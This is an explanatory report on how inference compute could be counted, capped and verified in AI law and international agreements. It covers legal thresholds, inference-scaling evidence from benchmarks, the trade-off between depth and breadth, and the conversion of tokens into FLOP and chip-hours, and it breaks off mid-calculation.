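# Counting, capping and verifying inference compute in international AI agreements

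## What inference compute is and why rules have counted training instead

Inference compute is the computation used to run an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its developer has trained it. Every chatbot answer and every line of code from a programming assistant uses some. Laws that use computing power to decide which AI models need oversight have mostly counted training compute, the computation used to make the model. That choice mattered less when models answered immediately and with little computation. Developers now get much of their models' performance by letting them compute for longer during use, and rules that count only training compute leave out this computation.

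### How a model spends compute

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the developer's computers feed the network a vast amount of text, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to improve later predictions. In further stages, developers may give the model tasks and reinforce whatever led to good results. During inference, the parameters stay fixed. The model takes in the user's text, produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs again to produce the next, so a longer answer uses more compute.

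Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A training run of 10^25 FLOP involves ten trillion trillion operations, and each increase of one in the exponent (an "order of magnitude") means ten times as many.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out long intermediate working before it answers. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) cites a chart from that announcement in which o1's score on a hard mathematics test rises with more training and also with more compute used to answer. A user can also increase inference compute by running the same model many times on one problem and keeping the best attempt. Agents use more as well. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as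 a web browser or a code editor. It acts, reads the result and decides what to do next, and each turn of the loop requires more inference. Combining these methods multiplies the total. An agent that takes 100 steps, writes 2,000 tokens at each and makes five attempts produces a million tokens, where a direct answer might have taken a few hundred. By Ord's account, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

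### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on developers of such models. The chapter containing this rule has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

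In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, together with a revenue test, to determine which firms must publish information about their safety practices. The law has been in force since January 2026 (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026).

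None of these laws sets a threshold for deployment inference, which serves users or does an organisation's own work without feeding into training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU rule, the rescinded US order and the UK's still voluntary code, and classes all three as not covering inference. That is right for deployment inference, but the EU does count much of the inference during training, where a model's outputs are used to train a model.

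Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer trains on synthetic data (text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one) that is not public, the total includes the compute used to generate it. This covers discarded data too, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers do not count compute used for tests of a finished model, failed experiments, or synthetic data that anyone can download. That last exemption looks like a gap, since a developer can exclude the compute used to generate its synthetic data by publishing the data. Providers make the estimate themselves, aim for accuracy within 30%, and document their assumptions.

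Ord notes that the code of practice accompanying the EU AI Act requires developers to take inference compute into account, which affects how they judge a model's risk. The code does not set a limit on inference compute.

### Why training was the easier target

A frontier training run is a single project with a beginning and an end. It costs so much that its operator has to plan the compute in advance, and can therefore tell beforehand whether the run will cross a threshold set in law. The run also finishes before release, so a regulator can act before anyone outside the company uses the model. Counting training compute suited the technology well for some years because, as Ansari puts it, a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations, and the results defined the frontier. A threshold let regulators single out a handful of systems and leave the rest of the industry alone.

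Rules have also focused on computing power partly because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why it is easier to oversee than data or algorithms. Frontier AI requires it, large clusters are hard to hide, and a state can withhold chips in a way it cannot withhold ideas. Chips are also easy to measure, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

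Those are properties of hardware, though, and chips that run models have them as much as chips that train models. The workloads differ. Deployment inference has no end point at which to total the compute used, and it consists of small requests from many customers, often generated by software. A cloud company can ask a customer who books thousands of chips for months what the booking is for, but Ansari observes that it is far harder to find out what such small requests are for. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Inference also spreads easily over many sites, while a big training run gains a lot from having its chips in one place.

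Counting inference compute also poses a conceptual difficulty. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance (2025)*, the essay in which Ord first set out his argument, describes training thresholds as a way to regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of objects. A model's training total is fixed, but its inference total depends on who runs it, on what, and for how long.

### Ord's argument

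Ord's claim is that inference can stand in for training, so that a model below a legal threshold may perform like one above it. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU figure, that uses 10,000 times its normal inference and so performs like a model trained with 10^27. Behind the example is a rule of thumb from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

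Ten thousand is four orders of magnitude, so the exponent rises from 24 to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or roughly 27. By the same rule, this model would reach the equivalent of the EU's threshold with about 27 times the usual inference, and California's with about 700 times. The rule is rough. According to the estimates Ord draws on, ten times more inference does about as much as three to ten times more pre-training (the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, on general text), and the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

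Ord has softened his view of how much inference scaling undermines training thresholds. In February 2025 he wrote that it "threatens to break this entire approach". By October he wrote that it "complicates" the approach, and added that thresholds need not be abandoned, since heavily trained models also gain from extra inference and the most capable systems will probably still be the ones that use the most compute. The milder view seems better. A training threshold still catches the most heavily trained models, but it no longer supports the assumption that every model below it is weak, especially when someone will spend heavily on a few tasks. Ord worries about a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who needs only a few very good answers and not a mass-market service.

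Ord considers some ways to fix this. A law could keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, say 10^24, for models that are later trained to use a lot of inference compute, though this would make the rule less clear-cut. Or regulators could test what models can do when given large inference budgets, and regulate them based on the results. According to Ord, the EU's AI Act allows for this second approach, but California's law does not.

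The effects of the shift depend on where the inference is used. If most of it goes into deployment, each copy of a model needs more chips. A hundredfold rise in inference per task then means that a developer with a given stock of chips can use a new model for only 1% as many tasks. Stealing a model's parameters gains the thief less, because the thief still has to pay to run the model. The same is true of downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters. Control over chips then matters more. But the chips can be in more places and have more owners, and Ord expects data-centre monitoring, customer checks and chip export controls to become less effective at controlling who has advanced AI.

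Developers can also use inference to improve the model itself. They can let a model think at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the long thinking, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself using a compute-intensive search through possible moves, then trained its network to predict the search's results. After 40 days, its rating with search was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

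This would be a problem for an agreement that limited only deployment, because a model keeps what it has learned this way even if its later inference allowance is small. It is less clear whether the loop works as well for language models; in October 2025 Ord had not seen a laboratory succeed with it. He also criticises the EU rule because, although inference during training counts towards the 10^25 total, the threshold requires oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market. A laboratory could therefore make a model much more capable without triggering that oversight, as long as it kept the model to itself.

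The line between the two kinds of inference is also less clear than the terms suggest. A company that sells a coding agent can save the sessions and train on them a year later. That later use moves the original inference from one category to the other, even though the chips did the same work.

### Counting, capping and verifying

Proposals to include inference in an agreement often treat counting, capping and verifying as one task, though each needs different tools. Counting means establishing how much inference ran, in some unit and over some period. Capping means setting a binding limit on it. Verifying means giving a party that does not trust the operator a way to check the count or whether the operator kept to the limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and wants it to work without exposing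 the operator's secrets.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to count training compute but does not cap it. A company may train a model of any size if it accepts the duties that apply above a threshold. Verification relies on the Commission's legal power to demand information and impose fines. Two rival states have no such authority over each other, so an agreement between them would need another means of verification.

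The technical feasibility of verification depends heavily on the task. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says parties could verify the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, now or in the near future. It also says that checks between geopolitical rivals would need more secure hardware and software than exist today. The expert estimates it collected for building verification into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

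Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but he found none adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. These are largely one researcher's judgements (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five), but the pattern is unsurprising. Companies built these tools to bill customers and catch abusive users, purposes for which the company running the chips wants the tools to work.

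No international agreement in force appears to count, cap or verify inference compute, judging by public reporting up to early December 2026. Two recent agreements between the United States and China, as reported, do not address compute. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

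A limit on inference compute does not look close. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that Washington would resist measures that stifled AI's development (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026), while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, with 20 other signatories and the EU's backing (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026), but the body does not yet exist.

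Researchers from the United States and China are meanwhile working on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two governments could turn shared safety goals into concrete claims that each side can check. They judge that the available mechanisms differ in maturity and still need research and testing.

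## How much capability extra inference buys

How much capability a cap on inference would remove depends on how much an operator gains from longer reasoning, repeated attempts and longer agent runs. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, using ten times as many tokens raised scores by more than ten percentage points on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

### Longer reasoning

A model's score often rises by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in the tokens it writes while reasoning. Ord found this pattern in results for Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the hardest problems in a standard collection of competition mathematics.

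Scores typically level off as thinking time increases, according to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Its publisher, ARC Prize, is a foundation that tests AI on puzzles people can solve and lists each model's score next to its cost. Sometimes spending more doesn't raise the score at all. In June 2025, on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's o3 at 6.5% for $0.83 a task and o3-pro, which computes for longer, at 4.9% for $7.55. By December, spending more did seem to raise scores on the same test. ARC Prize then reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a task, and 54% at about $30 for a system that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly. The second system cost about 14 times as much and scored about 16 points higher, but the underlying models differ, so the gain can't be attributed to extra inference alone.

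More reasoning per answer does not always mean more inference in total. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. It tried six levels of reasoning effort and two harnesses (the software that passes the game to the model and carries its memory from turn to turn). The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs:

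| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI-adapted harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the highest effort setting gave the best score at the lowest cost, probably because a model that reasons more at each turn works out the rules sooner and needs fewer turns. A limit on reasoning per answer could therefore have raised total inference on this test. The harness mattered more than the effort setting. At the highest effort, switching harness added 36 points and cut the cost by a third.

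Some tasks hardly respond to extra inference. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks across several fields, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. Models could submit an answer, keep working and submit again. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a budget 625 times the usual one raised scores by 0.3 points. Models often reached a good answer on this test, then replaced it with a poorer one as they kept working.

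Most of these runs ended before the model exhausted its budget. When the models got no feedback on whether they were right, more than 90% of runs on four of the five non-cyber benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer. A larger budget would not have helped those runs unless the model also found something new to try.

### Repeated attempts

Running the model again from scratch is one way to get something new. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

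1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 2% of success, ten independent attempts give at least one success 18% of the time, and a hundred give it 87% of the time. On average a success takes 1/p attempts, here 50. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes measuring the cost per success, which is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs 20 cents, a success costs $10 on average.

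Repeated attempts only help someone who can recognise the right answer. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a hundred attempts produce about two right answers. If software can run each candidate program against tests, or a proof checker can accept or reject each proof, the operator can keep a right one. Without such a check, picking at random brings the success rate back to 2%, and taking the most common answer fails whenever some wrong answer turns up more often than the right one. METR cites a 2024 experiment, *Large Language Monkeys*, in which the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold, but the common methods of choosing among the attempts stopped improving after several hundred.

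The formula also applies only to individual tasks, so a benchmark average can mislead. A model that scores 2% might have a 2% chance on every task, in which case retries help greatly, or it might always solve two tasks in a hundred and never the rest, in which case retries do nothing. Real benchmarks contain tasks with a mix of success rates. If those rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from near certainty down to one in 100,000, each tenfold increase in attempts puts roughly another fifth of the tasks within reach. The benchmark score can then climb steadily on a logarithmic axis of attempts, even though the curve for any single task rises steeply and then levels off.

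McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. They counted the ten runs as a success if any one succeeded, which assumes that the successful run can always be identified. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic fields, and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It added less than three percentage points on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). Newer models also gained less, and three of them (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

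Each of the ten short runs needs enough tokens to make progress. Together they overtook the single run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An operator could therefore avoid much of the effect of a limit on tokens per attempt when questions take a short answer, provided it could tell which answer was right, but doing so would be harder on long software jobs.

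Knowing whether an answer is right also helps within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the experimenters told the model whether each one was correct, and nine when they did not. Software can give this feedback on code or formal proofs, but there may be nobody who can give it on an open question in medicine or strategy.

### Longer agent runs

Agents get some of this feedback from their surroundings, such as a failed test or a working password, and can adjust. In March 2026 AISI and the security firm Irregular published results from hacking tasks with token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50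 million tokens. Models released from November 2025 onwards made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

These runs were cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, while some of Irregular's harder challenges cost close to $100. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell as the budget grew but then rose again, because past some point the extra steps mostly prolonged runs in which the agent had already made a mistake it couldn't recover from.

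METR usually reports an agent's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task it completes 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI applies the idea to hacking tasks but requires success 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The budget also affects the measured pace of progress. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months. For models released in the year before AISI's July analysis, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

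Long tasks need many tokens even when the agent uses them efficiently. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task with the time a person takes. The token count rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed five to ten times the tokens. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, while week-long work runs into billions. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which a model rebuilds existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

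Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* defines inference scaling as spending more on inference relative to what a person would cost for the same task, and separates this from using more compute because the task is larger. The difference matters because a fixed cap on tokens per task would rule out long jobs even for an agent that costs little for the work it does.

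Researchers disagree about whether agents are also becoming more expensive per hour of human work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord read costs off a 2025 METR chart. By his reading, OpenAI's o3 cost $40 per hour of human work at its cheapest and $350 on the longest tasks it could do, which took humans about an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and $120 was also the lowest hourly rate for METR's human engineers. Ord warns that the prices for the OpenAI models were estimates. His method also probably overstates costs, because it divides the maximum spend per run by the time horizon, and that maximum has to cover much longer tasks, whose results also help to set the horizon. Redwood disputes his conclusion, arguing that if a new model does better at the same small fraction of human cost, the gain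 did not come from inference scaling and does not bring agents any closer to being uneconomic.

On open-ended work, agents tend to do well early and then stall, so there is often a budget above which hiring people gets more done for the money. METR (2026) proposes measuring this budget and calls it the expenditure horizon. Its trial case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

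### What a logarithmic curve means for a cap

Most charts of inference scaling put cost on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the cost, for example from $1 to $10 to $100 to $1,000. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, warns that such a line looks like healthy progress. Costs that grow this way are typical of brute force, and Ord could not tell from OpenAI's chart for o1 how much better than brute force the model was. He also cites o3, which did very well on the first ARC-AGI test in late 2024, but at around $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3.

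Ord would be more impressed by a model whose performance rises faster with extra inference, or levels off higher, than by one that only achieves the same results with less inference. The 2026 models largely meet that standard. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed and were more reliable on five. Reductions in token use were less consistent.

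For a cap, the same arithmetic runs in reverse. If the score follows

score = a + b × log10(tokens)

then a tenfold cut in tokens removes b points and a hundredfold cut removes 2b. A cap that looks severe as a share of compute may then look mild on a scoreboard. How mild depends on b, which can be worked out roughly from the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured when they raised budgets above the usual published level. The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps.

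| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These numbers are rough. The figure for TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, is extrapolated to a tenfold increase in inference compute from a gain measured over a smaller increase. The FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems, and the gain varied between models by almost as much as the average gain.

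Still, the logarithmic rule clearly holds only over part of the range. On TerminalBench and AISI's hacking tasks, every model was still gaining at the largest budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On software tasks, the gain depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but nearly doubling the budget from 16 million added almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro. A cap that cut budgets from 10 million tokens to 1 million would therefore affect software work much more than one that cut them from 30 million to 16 million.

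Even where the rule holds, losing "only b points" can mean losing most of what a model can do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, that is about 18 points per tenfold increase, so a cut from 50 million to 5 million tokens would lower the success rate from 30% to about 12%, a loss of more than half the successes.

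How much extra inference helps also depends on how capability is measured. AISI's frontier horizon, measured in task length, falls from 14 hours to 2 when the inference budget shrinks twentyfold, or by a factor of about 4.5 for each tenfold cut. That is a much larger loss than a few points on a test. METR similarly argues that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%, because a user who can trust every result no longer needs to check them all.

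A smooth average also hides sharp jumps in performance on individual tasks. A limit of 25 million tokens would have stopped every model AISI tested from completing The Last Ones. Such a limit would not prevent this for long, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task. But newer models also tend to gain more from large budgets, so the same cap reduces their performance more.

### Depth and breadth

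The discussion so far has been about depth, the amount of compute used on one task, whether in a single long run or in many attempts at the same problem. A large stock of chips can also be used for breadth, which means running more copies of the model on different tasks at once. A cap on total inference affects depth and breadth very differently.

An operator that can produce a trillion tokens a day has enough for 20,000 agent runs of 50 million tokens each. After a tenfold cut, it can keep 2,000 runs at full length for the tasks it cares about most and drop the rest, which reduces breadth (the number of runs) by 90% without reducing depth (the tokens spent on each). Or it can keep all 20,000 runs at 5 million tokens each and accept somewhat worse results. A limit on total tokens leaves that choice to the operator, whereas a limit per task would restrict depth directly.

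Many of the most worrying uses need a lot of inference on very few tasks. Examples include breaking into one well-defended network and Ord's case of someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon. Ord points out that a user with only a few important tasks could multiply inference on them by a very large factor, such as 100,000. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost $10 each on average, and a few hundred of them would be negligible under a national ceiling on inference. Valuable work can also need a lot of inference on a single task. OpenAI has published how its model's chance of solving the Erdős unit-distance problem, a question in geometry, varies with the compute available to it, and only one attempt needs to succeed.

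Other uses have their effect through the number of tasks completed, most of which take a model little compute. Examples are fraud aimed at millions of people, surveillance of a whole population's messages and the replacement of large numbers of office workers. A cap on total compute reduces this work in direct proportion, so half the chips can do half as much. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies. Ord considers that number central to governance because it determines how large a new model's effect on the world is on the day it is ready.

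AI research uses inference for both breadth and depth. A laboratory wants many agents running experiments side by side, and some of those agents need long runs to make progress. The same is true of a state's hacking campaign against hundreds of targets. A cap on total inference would force such users to give up some breadth or some depth, so it would constrain them more than someone with a single target.

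### Trading inference against training

A cap on inference is also weaker if a developer can compensate with more training. Ord's estimate that ten times more inference can replace three to ten times more pre-training fits other comparisons. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a non-reasoning model of similar scale would need about ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model on three science and mathematics tests. The paper also finds decreasing returns to inference, which makes its author doubt that developers can simply shift compute between training and inference.

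*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, takes the substitution further, citing small models that, with extended reasoning, beat models 14 times larger at standard settings. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 is good evidence that a model below the threshold can be very capable, but weaker evidence of how much training compute extra inference can replace, because its performance also reflects training specifically for reasoning.

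Because gains level off, extra inference can substitute for training only up to a point. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score within the tested budget, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, levelled off near the top. More tokens on the same setup would probably not have let Sonnet 4.5 catch up. Better models also gain more from each extra token, so training and inference are partly complements. Ord's example gives a smaller model 10,000 times its normal inference, which is around where he expects gains to have levelled off, so it is better treated as an upper limit than as a typical case.

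The trade-off between training and inference looks quite different for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training on practice tasks. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more of this training. He argues that developers could manage such increases while they were starting from very little, but soon will not be able to. Most further progress from reasoning models would then have to come from longer reasoning each time someone uses them. That would make a cap on deployment inference more effective, because developers could not easily compensate with more training.

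Epoch AI doubts the estimate, which rests mainly on a comparison of the two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart, and thinks the returns to reinforcement learning may be higher. It also argues that the burden of long reasoning is temporary, because the inference cost of reaching a given capability has been falling five- to tenfold a year, partly as developers train small models to imitate large ones. Those small models seem to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the fall in cost may not carry over to real work.

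## Choosing a unit and converting tokens into it

AISI set its budgets in tokens, ARC Prize lists costs in dollars, and the EU's training threshold is in FLOP. A cap on inference would have to name one unit and give rules for converting the others into it. None of the candidate units is both easy for an outsider to check and closely tied to what the models can do.

### Six candidate units

A chip-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour. H100-equivalents express each chip as a multiple of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so that different chips can be added together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's advertised rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's rate, 1,979 trillion a second. Nvidia's newer GB200 comes to 2.53 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 to about 0.66.

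| Unit | Who can observe it | How an operator can game it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The operator, from its logs; each customer sees only its own | Give the model a vocabulary of longer tokens, or let it reason internally without writing | The size of the model |
| FLOP | The operator, from the model's design or from counters on the chip | Report only the arithmetic the model strictly needs, or omit integer operations | Memory and communication between chips |
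| Chip-hours | The operator and its cloud company; an inspector can count chips | Replace the chips with faster ones | How fast and how busy the chips are |
| H100-equivalent hours | Anyone who knows the chip types and the hours | Buy chips with modest arithmetic and a lot of memory | Memory, wiring and software |
| Energy | The operator, the electricity supplier, an inspector with a meter | Buy more efficient chips, or book computing as cooling | What the chips did with the energy |
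| Money | Buyer, seller and their auditors | Trade between related companies at an artificial price | Changes in price |

Outsiders can often get figures for money and energy first, but the two can be inconsistent. According to figures Epoch AI collected, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. But in a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's data-centre power at the end of that year at about three-quarters of its own. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain part of the gap. Spending also depends on contracts. Anthropic paid for the compute when cloud companies sold access to its models, but OpenAI did not when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models. A cap on spending would therefore have counted that inference for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

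The units agree more closely for OpenAI alone. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100-equivalents and its spending into 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, though, power capacity gave 384,000 and spending gave 506,000, which is about a third higher.

New chips also change how much inference a dollar or a megawatt provides. *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a GB200 at $1.86 an hour and an H100 at $1.17. But when each user receives 54 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.082 on the GB200 and $0.59 on the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's figures of 61,400 agents per megawatt on the GB300 and 2,600 on the H200. The number of operations can't be calculated from metered energy either, because the energy per operation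 depends on things the operator controls, such as the number format and the chip's voltage.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log chip-hours and the type of chip, and for inference also the model and the tokens. The companies would then convert the hours into H100-equivalents and publish the conversion ratios. This seems the most practical arrangement, because an inspector can compare chip-hours with the hardware on site, and the parties can recalculate from the original log if a ratio turns out to be wrong.

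### From tokens to FLOP

The usual estimate for inference is

FLOP = 2 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the chips multiply every active parameter by some number and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called the active ones, for any one token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). A token therefore takes about 2 × 17 billion = 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP, and a million tokens take about 3.4 × 10^16. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure about 24 times too high.

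The estimate ignores attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. With standard attention, the cost per token is closer to

FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × width × earlier tokens

where width is the length of the list of numbers with which the model represents each token. Take a hypothetical model with 17 billion active parameters, 48 layers and a width of 5,120. The attention term equals the parameter term once the text reaches about 35,000 tokens. Agents regularly go beyond that. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent on many kinds of chip, and the median request to DeepSeek's V4 Pro had 88,000 tokens of input. At that length the hypothetical model would need about 3.5 times the FLOP that the simple formula gives. Some newer models use cheaper kinds of attention in many of their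 layers, so the correction differs from model to model.

Cached input causes the opposite error, making the simple formula overstate the work. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every turn, and the operator can store the results of processing that history instead of computing them again. In the AgentX sessions, more than 95% of the input was reusable, and the median answer was 413 tokens long. If the system reuses 95% of an 88,000-token input, the model processes only about 4,800 tokens, including the answer, so applying the formula to all 88,400 tokens overstates the work 18-fold.

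How much input an operator reuses depends on its system. In one setup of MiniMax M3 on GB200 chips, each group of chips stored its own processed input, and sessions were often sent to a group that didn't hold theirs. The system reused 28.8% of the input when it could have reused 96%. It therefore processed about 18 times as much input as necessary, although the number of tokens logged was the same.

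Draft models cause a further mismatch between output tokens and operations. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses together. This saves time but takes more operations. If the large model processes five positions and keeps three tokens, it does two-thirds more arithmetic than if it had generated those three tokens one at a time, and the draft model's own arithmetic adds to the total.

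The FLOP total also doesn't account for number format. An Nvidia A100 can do 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, according to the manufacturer's figures in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Strictly, integer operations are not FLOP, so a treaty would need to include them by name, as President Biden's executive order did by counting "integer or floating-point operations". A treaty would also have to choose between counting the operations a model needs in theory and counting those the hardware executes, which include repeated work and rejected guesses.

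### From FLOP to chip time

To turn FLOP into chip time, one has to assume a utilisation rate, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that the model uses:

seconds = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

For a million Maverick tokens on an H100 in 8-bit format, this gives

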